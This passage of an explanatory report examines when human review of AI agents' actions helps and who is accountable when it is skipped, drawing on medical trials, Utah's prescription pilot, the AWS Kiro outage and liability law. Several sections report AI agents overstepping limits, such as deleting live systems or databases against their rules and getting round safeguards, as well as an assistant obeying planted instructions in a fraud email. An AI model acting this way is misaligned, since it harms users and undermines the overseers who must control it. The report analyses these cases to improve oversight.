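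| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The model shows that more human review can reduce safety, but not that it does so in any real product. The 64% figure is also not a sensible target for everyday use. Turan deliberately filled the set with difficult actions, and the guard was poor at telling safe ones from dangerous ones, so many had to be referred to the person. A better guard could refer far fewer. The imagined reviewer is also much better than Anthropic's testers, who missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

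In Yan's experiment, seeing fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The group with automated review saw ten prompts instead of 18, and these included every overreach action. They still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who saw all 18. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, but choosing the right cases was not enough to make people refuse them.

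What the assistant asks may matter as much as how often it asks. Auto mode was far better than the testers at recognising destructive commands, while most of its own misses concerned whether the user had consented. This suggests letting the machine judge whether a command is dangerous and asking users about things that only they know. For Marta, that could mean an "ask" rule for payments alone, with a prompt that reads "You didn't say whether to book. Spend €412 on a flight on the evening of the 13th?" She would see a few such prompts a month. An experiment with planted errors could measure whether people answer questions like this more carefully than ordinary permission prompts.

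## Whether human review improves high-stakes decisions

Marta's €412 is small compared with what doctors, bankers and engineers put at risk when they rely on AI. A reviewer can correct an AI's errors but can also overrule it when it is right, and the delay can itself do harm. Human review therefore improves decisions only if it prevents more harm by correcting errors than it causes by overturning correct decisions and delaying action.

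### When a reviewer does more good than harm

Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. If reviewers put right every error they catch, review pays off on average when

e × c × (cost of an error) > (1 − e) × f × (cost of a wrong reversal) + (cost of delay per decision)

Suppose a company's assistant decides whether to pay each of 1,000 invoices and gets 950 right. A reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors (40%) but also overturns 38 of the correct decisions (4%), so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.2%. If every mistake costs €100 and each review costs €1 in time, the corrections save the company €2,000, but the new mistakes and review time cost it €4,800.

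Suppose one of the 50 errors is a €200,000 payment to a fraudster who has changed a supplier's bank details, and the same reviewer stops it by phoning the supplier. Accuracy is still 93.2%, but the company is about €197,000 better off. If the reviewer had only a 40% chance of catching that payment, the company would still be about €77,000 better off on average. It could gain more by sending the reviewer only large payments to new bank details, which would avoid most of the 38 wrong reversals.

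If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and we ignore the time and money spent on review, review improves decisions when c ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e, where c is the chance that the reviewer overturns a wrong decision, f is the chance that they overturn a right one, and e is the machine's error rate. The reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one when the machine is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely when it is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who improved decisions last year can therefore make them worse this year, with the same skill, because the machine has become more accurate.

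*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

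Most of those experiments used much weaker AI than today's. They also measured average performance, so they are weak evidence of whether a person would have stopped the €200,000 payment.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Recent medical trials have tested how often doctors catch AI errors by planting some in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while some of the other group's suggestions contained serious clinical errors.

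About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. Those given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the AI fully protected them. Because both groups had AI, the trial compares the effects of wrong and right advice and cannot show whether doctors do worse with AI than without it.

Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues reported a 2023 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual references, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

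A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help physicians tell good advice from bad. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI judged six cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, as in the earlier trial. The treatment group also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a score and a traffic light for each case, based on the average of three AI models from different families.

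The treatment group scored significantly higher. The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, which a general warning to be careful does not do. But if all three of the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician could see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

### Diagnosis by AI alone

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians got 36% right with reference materials and 22% without them. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system diagnosed 80% correctly and physicians 47%.

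The gap is large, but some of it reflects who took part. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that hospitals usually send such difficult cases to specialists or teams from several disciplines, and the comparison included neither. This objection applies less to the emergency cases, because generalists often see such patients.

The study compared MAI-DxO working alone with physicians working alone on simulated cases. No physician reviewed the system's diagnoses, so the study did not test supervised care. A doctor who substituted their own diagnosis at every disagreement would lower accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to about 36%. A doctor who intervened only after noticing something the system lacked, such as an unrecorded symptom, could raise it above 83%. The effect of real supervision would depend on how well doctors choose when to intervene, which the study did not measure.

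An earlier study in *Science* came closer to ordinary practice by testing an OpenAI model on actual emergency cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston ran the test. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it flagged a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, in the patient's records as a possible cause of the symptoms. But doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's answers did not affect their care.

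EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the MAI-DxO simulation did not establish how patients would fare, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. The most useful study would assign some patients to AI with a doctor who can overrule it and others to AI alone. That would be hard to justify ethically for dangerous conditions, so researchers may have to start with decisions where a mistake does little harm.

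### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has begun a gradual version of this experiment. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that the state exempted from some of its rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that a patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. The service can only renew prescriptions that a licensed professional has issued, and it excludes controlled drugs.

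Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals is meant to remove doctors in stages. Doctronic's physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and review the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and refers patients to a clinician when its own rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases. Physicians were still reviewing the renewals seven months after the launch, so the early results come from decisions that physicians supervised.

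In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. For every 100 of these recommendations, the first physician accepted 91 and asked for more information about nine. A second physician reviewed those nine and approved about six. If the second physician was right, two-thirds of the requests for more information only delayed a suitable renewal. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

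Doctronic adds the 91 and the six together and reports that physicians found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. That count is generous because a renewal passed if either physician approved it, and the second physician saw only the ones that the first had questioned. A second review of the 91 might have found more problems. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss anything it had failed to ask about. The State of Utah's presentation *Healthcare AI* adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, but this comparison has the same weakness if they all worked from the same answers.

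The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, relayed by Nonalgorithmic, for January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they make up more than 2% of that group, which is a good reason for a human check if the possible harm is serious.

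Doctronic also reports no adverse events. This is reassuring about the pilot so far, but when doctors authorise every renewal, it cannot show that the AI would be safe without them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, updated about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits yet.

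Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' histories have often changed when he sees them after six months. Some of the medicines also require blood tests. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public evidence that the system has access to test results or doctors' notes. They write that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

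The state's best reply is that ordinary renewals can be careless too. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with only a limited look at recent tests and changes in the patient's health, but it concedes that precise national data are scarce. If many clinics work this way, the AI might ask more questions than the doctor it replaces. Slow renewals also do harm, because patients can run out of medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. These figures come from a company selling a remedy, but the harm from delay should still be counted.

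Both sides could learn more if reviewing doctors had the patient's full record, including recent blood tests. The doctors' disagreements with the AI would then show what it was missing. Utah has since started an independent evaluation and tightened its requirements on electronic health records. It has kept doctor review for riskier decisions. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorised another AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case.

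### Banks and trading systems

Some financial decisions happen too quickly for anyone to review. In August 2012, faulty software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, staff had received 97 automated emails before the market opened that mentioned an error. Nobody acted on them, because staff did not generally treat such emails as alerts. The regulator faulted the firm for lacking adequate automatic controls to stop the orders before they reached the market.

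Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks are restricting their own AI agents in response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face. The banks are separating their agents from critical systems, keeping passwords out of the agents' reach and limiting how long the agents can run. They are also preparing to keep operations going if they have to shut an agent down. The banks had already blocked outside agents from making transactions in customers' accounts.

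Most of these controls work without a person approving each action. People still decide what an agent may access and when to shut it down, but they do so before the agent starts or after an alarm. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and reported what banks are doing, but not whether it works.

### The disputed outage at Amazon Web Services

Engineers changing a live system usually have more time than a trading firm does. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to manage their costs. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

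An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the outage was caused by "user error-specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to The Standard. Amazon also called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one part of mainland China. The newspaper reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, but Amazon called that claim "entirely false", according to Docker, which sells software for isolating programs.

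According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee gave a different account, describing at least two outages in which engineers let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. The employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week, which may have encouraged people to give it more work.

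The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Kiro may have chosen a destructive fix, and the access controls may have wrongly allowed it. Gizmodo reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but that it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions than usual. Docker argues that Amazon had given an agent the powers of a human operator in a system that actually relied on a colleague asking "are you sure?" to prevent mistakes.

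If the reports are right, the outage is evidence against skipping review. Asking why a live service had to be deleted would have taken a second engineer a few minutes, whereas the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon appears to agree to some extent, since it says it later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. But the reviewer would have to know what the environment was for, and a volume number alone, like the one in the PocketOS case, does not show that.

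### Hiring and lending

Public authorities and employers often count on human reviewers to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair.

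Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed the AI's recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Human oversight did not prevent discriminatory outcomes when the AI was discriminatory. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

These reviewers departed from the AI's advice in almost half of all cases, so they were not simply approving it, but they did so as often when the AI was fair as when it was biased. In the formula, a reviewer who overturns right and wrong decisions equally often has c = f, and raises accuracy only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. The experiment compared fair and biased AI rather than right and wrong decisions, so the formula applies only loosely, but the result shows why an employer cannot treat frequent disagreement as proof of useful oversight.

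Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case. Suppose a bank's AI approves 60 of every 100 applicants of one nationality and 45 of every 100 equally creditworthy applicants of another. Each rejection can come with a plausible reason, such as a short employment history, and a loan officer who sees one file at a time cannot notice the gap. A monthly count of approvals by nationality would quickly reveal it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise argues for going beyond human checks of AI suggestions.

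More accurate AI can make reviewers less useful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess nearly 8,000 CVs for a software engineering job, using AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less effort on each CV and judged candidates less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. They had incentives to choose well, so paying reviewers for accuracy may not solve the problem.

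People catch some bad advice in public services. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. It also describes its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds. The results may differ because a child welfare worker may know things about a family that the algorithm was not given, whereas participants in an experiment usually see only what the researchers show them.

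### Which decisions need a person

The value of review depends on how quickly someone must decide, whether anyone can undo the result and whether the reviewer has information the machine doesn't. People therefore have different roles in the cases above.

| Decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | What a reviewer could add | Most useful human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share trade | Less than a second | Rarely | Almost nothing in time | Set limits in advance and stop the system |
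| Deleting a live system | Minutes or more | Only with separate backups | Knowledge of who depends on it | Approve before it happens |
| Renewing a prescription | Usually days | The prescription, but not always the harm | Recent tests and changes in health | Review selected cases with the full record |
| Diagnosing a difficult illness | Minutes to weeks | Sometimes, if treatment has not begun | An examination and the patient's own account | Form a view before seeing the AI's |
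| Shortlisting job applicants | Days | Until someone gets the job | Results across many applicants | Audit the pattern and hear appeals |

Review is easiest to justify when a decision can wait but cannot be reversed, because a short delay does little harm compared with the possible loss. Reviewers can often let a reversible decision go ahead and check it later in a batch.

Decisions that are both urgent and irreversible are harder. A person who has three seconds to approve a transfer will probably add little except delay. The organisation can instead cap the amount, add a waiting period or keep the agent from making such decisions. If delay is the greater danger, as when a hospital system detects that a patient's heart has stopped, it makes sense to raise the alarm at once and let people cancel it.

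Independent information matters in every row. Before paying for a reviewer, an organisation could ask what information that person will have that the agent lacked, then use cases with known answers to measure how often the reviewer catches bad decisions and how often they overturn good ones. If the reviewer has no extra information and overturns good decisions about as often as bad ones, the money would be better spent on better records, regular audits or tighter limits on what the agent can do.

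## Who is accountable when nobody reviewed the action

An employer that stops paying for a reviewer who adds nothing may make better decisions on average, but some decisions will still go wrong. Somebody then has to explain what happened, repair the damage and bear the cost, and it is less obvious who that should be when no reviewer approved the action.

### One bad payment and the parties behind it

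Suppose Marta's employer chose and set up her AI assistant, and she pays for work trips from her own bank account and claims the money back. She asks the assistant to arrange her trip to Lisbon. A fraudster posing as the conference organisers has emailed her to ask for a €1,900 hotel deposit. An automated reviewer allows the payment, the assistant makes it, and Marta discovers the fraud when she arrives and the hotel has no booking.

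The fraudster is the guiltiest party and the hardest to find. Five others contributed.

| Party | What it knew | What it could control | What it agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | That the assistant could pay, but nothing about this email | Access to her account, and perhaps the approval setting | The terms of use and her bank's conditions |
| Her employer | That staff would use the assistant to book travel | Which tools and permission settings staff could use | A contract with the assistant's supplier |
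| Assistant supplier | That fraudsters target assistants through email | Default settings, prompts, the automated reviewer and the logs | To provide the service, usually with limited liability |
| Model developer | How often the model obeyed planted instructions in tests | The model's training, but not this product's settings | A contract with the supplier, but none with Marta |
| Payment service | The payee, the amount and that the payee was new | Limits, holds and extra confirmations | To carry out payments that the customer authorises |

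In this case, different parties had the knowledge and the control needed to stop the payment. The model developer knew most about the general weakness but nothing about this payment. The payment service could have held the money for a day but did not know what Marta wanted. Only Marta could have said that she expected no deposit, and nobody asked her. One company can also fill two roles, as Anthropic does when it supplies both Claude Code and the model inside it.

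*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, divides authority in such cases into three layers: developers write the system's instructions and decide when it asks for confirmation, deployers supply the credentials and set limits, and users make the immediate request. In Brinsa's example, an employee asks for a draft reply to a complaint, the employer has connected the assistant to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has built it to send without confirmation, so no single instruction would explain a leak of private data.

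### What Marta's own choice changes

If Marta clicked "Yes" on the payment, she authorised it and bears more of the responsibility, but how much more depends on what the prompt showed her. A prompt that read "Hotel deposit, Lisbon, €1,900" would have left out the most important fact, that neither she nor the organisers had ever paid into this account. Suppliers also know that people approve most of the dangerous commands they see, so a supplier can't fairly treat a click as proof that somebody checked.

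She might instead have set a standing rule that allowed all travel payments. In that case, she accepted its ordinary risks, such as a flight that costs more than she would have chosen to pay. It is harder to argue that she accepted payments to criminals. Similarly, an employer who gives someone a company card accepts some poor purchases but not every fraud against the cardholder.

The user's share of responsibility is smallest if she only left a default in place. The supplier chose that default for everyone, knew more about its risks than she did, and benefits from an assistant that rarely interrupts. But she kept using the assistant and might have been able to change the setting. If her employer had locked it, the employer would be responsible for that choice.

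European payment law depends on a similar distinction. Under the EU's 2015 second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, but the customer usually bears the loss from an authorised one, even if a fraudster tricked her into making it. The directive was written when there was no reason to consider whether connecting an assistant to an account amounts to consent to every payment the assistant then makes.

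Banks have trouble even establishing the facts, since they may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a discussion at a banking conference in November about how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers discussed such cases long before AI assistants could make payments. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for the result if a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. The operating manual, written or implied, marks the boundary because it describes what the machine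 will do, which gives the operator control.

Matthias argues that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. He concludes that nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them. One of his examples is an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this because the lift had altered its own program since leaving the factory.

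Matthias thought society would have to live with this gap or give up learning machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic. He also rejected the idea of having an expert confirm every decision, arguing that nobody would need the machines if each one could have an expert in charge of it. His example was a system that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist to confirm its findings.

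Marta's assistant fits the argument imperfectly. The model inside it doesn't usually retrain itself while booking a trip, but its next step depends on emails and tool results that its developer has never seen, so its exact behaviour is about as hard to predict as the lift's. Nobody could have predicted this payment to this fraudster, but the kind of mistake was foreseeable, because every supplier knows that strangers send deceptive emails to assistants. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without adequate warnings, but sets this aside as a different point. That point is more useful in Marta's case, because a supplier can be responsible for releasing a product with a known weakness even if it could not foresee the particular loss.

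### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one problem out of several. His is the culpability gap, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They add three more:

- A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their actions to one another. Marta's manager asks why she sent €1,900 to a stranger, and she doesn't know.
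- A public accountability gap opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor built the system that stopped their benefits.
- An active responsibility gap concerns the future. People who design or use AI may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it.

Learning machines are only one cause of unclear responsibility. Large organisations already had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a partly automated car, those involved include the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, the other drivers whose data trained the system, a standards agency, a traffic regulator and the body that licenses drivers.

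A remedy for one gap can leave another open. An insurance fund could repay Marta within a week without anyone having to work out why the assistant treated the email as genuine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "legal solutionism" to expect new liability rules alone to solve the problem. They also explain that unassigned blame does harm because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

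### The sceptics' reply

Other philosophers doubt that any of this is new. Simpson and Müller (2016, discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci) point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if everybody took reasonable precautions. They think society must reduce the total risk from a technology and keep the risk to each individual low. If engineers make failures as rare as technically feasible, the remaining accidents involve a culpability gap but no injustice.

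Negligence law offers a way to decide what counts as reasonable. In a formula from a 1947 ruling by the American judge Learned Hand, someone is careless if they omit a precaution although

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose that one in 20,000 assistant payments to new payees goes to a fraudster, with an average loss of €1,900. The expected loss is 9.5 cents per payment. If a one-day hold would prevent half of that loss and costs the payment service 2 cents per payment, it saves 4.75 cents, and leaving it out is careless. Marta needs 15 seconds to read a request properly, which is about 8.3 cents of her time at €20 an hour. If she would catch only 13.6% of the frauds, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, reading saves 1.3 cents. By this test she was right not to read, and reading would be worth her time only if she caught at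 least 88% of the frauds. Applying the test does not require knowing how the model reached its decision.

These prices and fraud rates are invented, and nobody has measured them well for real assistants. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a similar answer. They accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and tolerable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume a settled standard of care for AI when lawyers still disagree about what it should be. They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who thinks unpredictable systems may not fit the usual legal assumptions about what a defendant could foresee.

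The sceptics are more convincing about Marta's payment, because email fraud is old, its losses can be estimated, and cheap precautions exist. Their reply is less convincing when an agent does something that hardly anyone had thought to guard against, as when OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to get around restrictions.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

People often assign blame long before anyone has worked out what was reasonable. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest person, absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, and this protects the technology's reputation.

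Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident but kept the reactor running. Even so, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a headline less than two weeks later.

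Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press called it a computer mistake. Elish suggests two reasons the technicians weren't blamed. The public heard about the overdoses almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had no way to see that the machine had failed. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and they appear to have had a chance to intervene, as anyone who pressed "Yes" does.

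In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. There was some basis for blaming the driver, since investigators had reason to think she was watching her phone. Elish objects that the blame stopped with her, although others had designed her job, which was to watch a car that almost never needed help.

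Experiments suggest that ordinary people reason similarly. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described to participants fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found in a laboratory experiment that people who delegated a decision to a machine could escape punishment more easily than those who delegated it to another person.

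If both results carry over to assistants, Marta would get too much of the blame because she was supervising, and the manager who chose the assistant would get too little because he had delegated. Imagined car crashes and a laboratory game are weak evidence for that conclusion. Elish also studied press coverage and public opinion more than court judgments, and courts have time to consider the responsibility of people other than the operator.

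### Oversight rules that protect the system

Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a legal duty to have a human in charge can make the accountability problem worse. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies rely on. If overseers can't reliably correct an algorithm, the requirement does little to protect the public, but it lets an agency adopt a flawed system and defend it by saying that a person makes the final decision. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

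One of Green's cases is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to footage of a thief. The software's defenders could say that it only produced a lead for detectives to check, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. That was true, but it drew attention away from the decision to use the software at all.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This puts responsibility on the people who decide to deploy the system, before anyone is harmed.

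The proposal fits companies less well, because they have no public forum that approves their purchases. There is also a risk that employers cite Green's criticism but ignore the remedy, removing approval prompts without producing any evidence about what replaces them. Mitchell and colleagues, who want developers, deployers and users to share the work of oversight, describe the same pattern in the private sector, where the industry tells users, through interface messages and guidelines, to review and double-check, but its products give them almost no means to do it well.

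### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on the kind of duty that Green criticises, but it tries to make the overseer capable. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

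Neither article requires a person to approve every action. Article 14 ties the measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a monitored system with a stop button might comply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that books travel will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

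The AI Act also doesn't give Marta a claim for her money. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and can't exclude this liability by contract. If a manufacturer doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

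The directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as Marta's €1,900. If her assistant had erased ten years of family photographs, she might have a claim. PocketOS would not have had one for its deleted database, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. To recover the money, Marta has to rely on payment law, her contracts, or proving under national law that somebody was careless.

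### Courts and regulators in North America

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it told him he could claim the discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow that, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

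The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent policies. Air Canada paid because the chatbot spoke for the company. By the same reasoning, a hotel that receives a booking from Marta's personal assistant could reasonably hold her to it, because the assistant speaks for her.

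The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). It applies to users as well as developers, so Marta could not make that argument if her assistant harmed somebody in California.

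The law bars the defence that "the AI did it", but it doesn't decide who pays. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, about what was foreseeable and about other people's share of the fault. A court might attribute 50% of the €1,900 loss to the assistant's supplier, 30% to the payment service and 20% to Marta, leaving her €380 short. The supplier could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the assistant did, which is the legal form of Matthias's argument.

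Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that agents are independent actors. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", as Brinsa reports, and claimed that when companies had described a system as out of control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. He holds customers responsible as well as developers, and says businesses that use agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

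Ferguson is right that software has no legal authority of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes the same point about AI wallets, which existing US law cannot hold responsible. But his description fits some cases badly. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its written rules, so it was not simply doing what it had been told. Brinsa answers that the agent never exceeded the access people had given it, so the question is no longer who gave the order but who left the token where the agent could get it.

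Brinsa also stresses that Ferguson's remarks are enforcement policy, not law. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He argued that a supplier of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will misuse it. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. So a supplier might persuade Ferguson that it had no reason to expect what happened, although that gets harder with each published incident. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

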